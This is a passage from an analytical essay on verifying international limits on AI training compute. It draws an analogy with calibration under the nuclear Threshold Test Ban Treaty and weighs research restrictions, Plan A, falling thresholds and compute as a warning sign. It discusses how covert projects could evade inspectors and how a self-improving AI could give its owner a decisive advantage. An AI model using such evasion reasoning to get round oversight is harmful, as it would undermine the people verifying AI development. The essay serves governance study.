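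In February 1990 the Bush administration's report to Congress dropped the finding of "likely" violations. New protocols in June provided for measurements like CORRTEX at tests with planned yields above 50 kilotons and for on-site inspection above 35. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) attributes ratification that December to the success of the joint experiments. van der Vink and Paine think the long delay had less to do with measurement than with American disagreement about whether to limit testing at all. Both accounts can be true, since better measurements removed an argument opponents had been using.

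### Why one calibration isn't enough for compute

The treaty's formula has the same structure as the one for effective compute. In logarithms,

log(effective compute) = log(training compute) + log(algorithmic efficiency)

Training compute corresponds to the yield, and algorithmic efficiency corresponds to the site correction. In both cases, an observer who gets the correction wrong will conclude that a limit was breached when it wasn't.

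The analogy with nuclear testing fails because algorithmic efficiency keeps changing. Once scientists had calibrated the Kazakh test site, the result remained valid for every later explosion in the same rock. If efficiency rises 3× a year, a calibration for AI training will be wrong by a factor of two in less than eight months, and at 20× a year, in less than three months. Efficiency also differs widely between models from the same company, so a measurement of one may be a poor guide to the next.

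A developer can also adopt a more efficient training method overnight, with nothing for an outsider to see. The Soviet Union, by contrast, couldn't alter the rock deep under Kazakhstan, and the treaty confined its tests to designated sites. It could in theory have muffled an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, but Daley notes that experts disagreed about how practical this was.

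The nearest equivalent to a calibration explosion would be a declared training run that both sides watch, repeated every few months. It would show how much capability a country's current methods yield for a known amount of compute. A country could still hold back its best method, but it could not then cite that method to explain a later jump without admitting that it had withheld it. As with the test ban, the parties would need to start these runs before a dispute, when neither has an accusation to defend.

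### Whether a lawful gain is harmless

Suppose investigators find that a rival's tenfold gain in effective compute came from a new training method and that the run stayed within the limit. The rival is innocent, but its model is as capable as one from an illegal run ten times larger with the old method. The jump is then strong evidence that training has become more efficient, which is a reason to reconsider the limit.

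There is a good case for accepting the gain. The parties promised to limit computation, and the rival kept its promise. If a country faces the same penalty for a lawful advance as for a secret training run, it has less reason to comply. The new model may also only match one that already exists elsewhere, in which case it doesn't raise the highest level of AI capability in the world. An open discovery can spread to the other parties too, so it needn't give one of them a lasting advantage.

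This case is much weaker if the limit exists to hold back capability. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building AI far smarter than people until researchers know how to control it. For that purpose, it makes little difference whether a dangerous model came from more chips or a better method. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the limit is for, but also about whether governments could restrain research in practice and what would be lost if they did.

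### Restricting research as well

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea, but they consider them necessary here. They take 3× a year as the historical rate of algorithmic progress. At that rate, the smallest cluster that inspectors need to watch shrinks by two-thirds every year. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be enough to train a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

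Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden advances than about steady progress, which would give some warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. They also fear that researchers will find an approach quite unlike present methods that needs very little compute, which a limit on large training runs wouldn't stop.

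Their draft would restrict only research that leads towards more capable general AI or undermines verification. It would leave narrow applications such as self-driving cars alone. They think monitoring is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would rely on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Inspectors who found an unknown method in a permitted training run would treat it as evidence of forbidden research.

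Such a rule would also make a capability jump stronger evidence of a breach. In the earlier example, a fifth of compliant countries showed a jump. If restrictions on research cut that to one in fifty, the likelihood ratio would rise from 2.5 to 25, and a jump alone would raise the probability of a breach from 2 percent to 34 percent. The breach might be forbidden research instead of a covert training run, but far fewer innocent explanations would need to be ruled out.

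Restricting research would be hard to enforce, because a new idea can start with one person and a small experiment, and many past innovations needed less compute than the draft treaty would monitor. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but says that some aren't ready and others may be undesirable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse the power to track researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligent system.

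### More compute with slower algorithms

Plan A would hold back algorithmic progress too but let monitored compute grow, since a covert project can copy algorithms but not chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, describes a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same rate. AI would advance quickly until the mid-2030s and then pause at about the level of the most gifted people.

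Suppose the declared projects have 200 times as much compute as a hidden one. If they add enough chips to increase their effective compute tenfold, their lead grows to 2,000 times. If the same gain comes from an algorithm that the hidden project can copy, their lead stays at 200 times, and the hidden project's effective compute also grows tenfold.

Plan A is not expected to work forever. It calculates that a project with the 1.5 percent of chips that might escape inspectors would need more than a decade before its AI could improve itself fast enough to give its owner a decisive advantage. Astral Codex Ten adds that once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, anyone could be hiding the necessary hardware, and two countries that don't trust each other could no longer make such a deal. The plan is therefore to use the time to make AI safe, and then end the deal.

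Tom Davidson, who led the study that introduced the compute-equivalent gain, objects that the extra chips would be "dry tinder". While the agreement lasts, its rules would keep most of these chips away from research on more capable AI. If the agreement collapsed, the chips' owners could quickly switch them to that research, and progress might be far faster than if the chips had never existed.

A member of the AI Futures Project has suggested a variant that would address this by relying mainly on a compute cap. If the agreement failed, the countries would have fewer chips to race with. The variant should also be easier to enforce, because inspectors can count chips but not ideas. A tight cap would also slow the algorithmic progress that depends on large runs and experiments.

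The drawback is that more of the remaining progress would come from algorithms, the kind of progress hidden projects can use. Lawful jumps would also be more common than under strict limits on research, so each jump would be weaker evidence of a breach. Davidson's objection matters most to someone who expects the agreement to collapse suddenly. Someone who expects it to last but expects determined cheating has more reason to prefer Plan A's original design.

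### Lowering the limit as efficiency rises

Governments could instead leave research alone and reduce the compute limit to offset each gain. If efficiency rises by a factor r each year, the limit after t years would be

C_limit = C_0 / r^t

Lowering the compute limit as algorithms improve keeps the permitted effective compute constant. The rule is clear, and researchers could keep working on useful methods without making the largest lawful model more capable. Scher and colleagues would allow changes to their thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and for that reason they would require only a small number of governments to approve a change.

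The limit would soon become hard to enforce. If it had to fall 3× a year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would reach 10^22 in a little over four years. At 20× a year, it would take about eighteen months. Even a cluster small enough to escape the draft treaty's monitoring could then break the limit in about a week. American advisers on nuclear testing suggested in 1988 that governments lower the yield limit step by step as their monitoring network proved reliable, but a compute limit would have to fall even if monitoring had not improved.

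The parties would also have to agree on r. If they based it on the average developer's progress, the most efficient developer could still advance. If they based it on the best developer's progress, everyone else would lose permitted capability. The best developer would also have a reason to hide its improvements, since reporting them would lower its own limit. A fixed schedule avoids that incentive but can't respond to a sudden leap.

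The European Union already plans to update its compute threshold, but for a different purpose. Erben and colleagues advise using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer regulation. They think it gets harder to track a fixed level of capability with a compute threshold as efficiency improves. A threshold that follows the leading models will normally rise as developers use more compute, whereas one tied to a fixed level of capability has to fall.

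### Compute as a warning sign

Daley avoids much of this difficulty because the threshold in his reference case rules out only undeclared runs. He describes compute as "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself". A lawful jump from a better algorithm would then suggest that compute was becoming a less useful indicator, and the parties would need to change what they monitored.

This is probably the easiest of these agreements to negotiate, because both countries can keep developing AI and let their researchers look for better methods. Each gets some protection against a surprise that might lead it into an expensive emergency effort. Daley thinks the bargain makes sense only if neither side expects a small lead to turn into lasting dominance. A country that thinks it is about to win such a lead would have little reason to warn its rival.

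Changing the indicator would also give opponents a chance to wreck the agreement. Daley expects some to demand ever stricter monitoring for that purpose and to present their demands as engineering requirements. He proposes that the parties test monitoring systems together before settling their positions, using agreed assumptions about how a cheat would behave and publishing the range of uncertainty where they can. Scientists did comparable work for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. An indicator for AI could be out of date much sooner than that, so Daley wants short cycles of testing that governments can keep revising.
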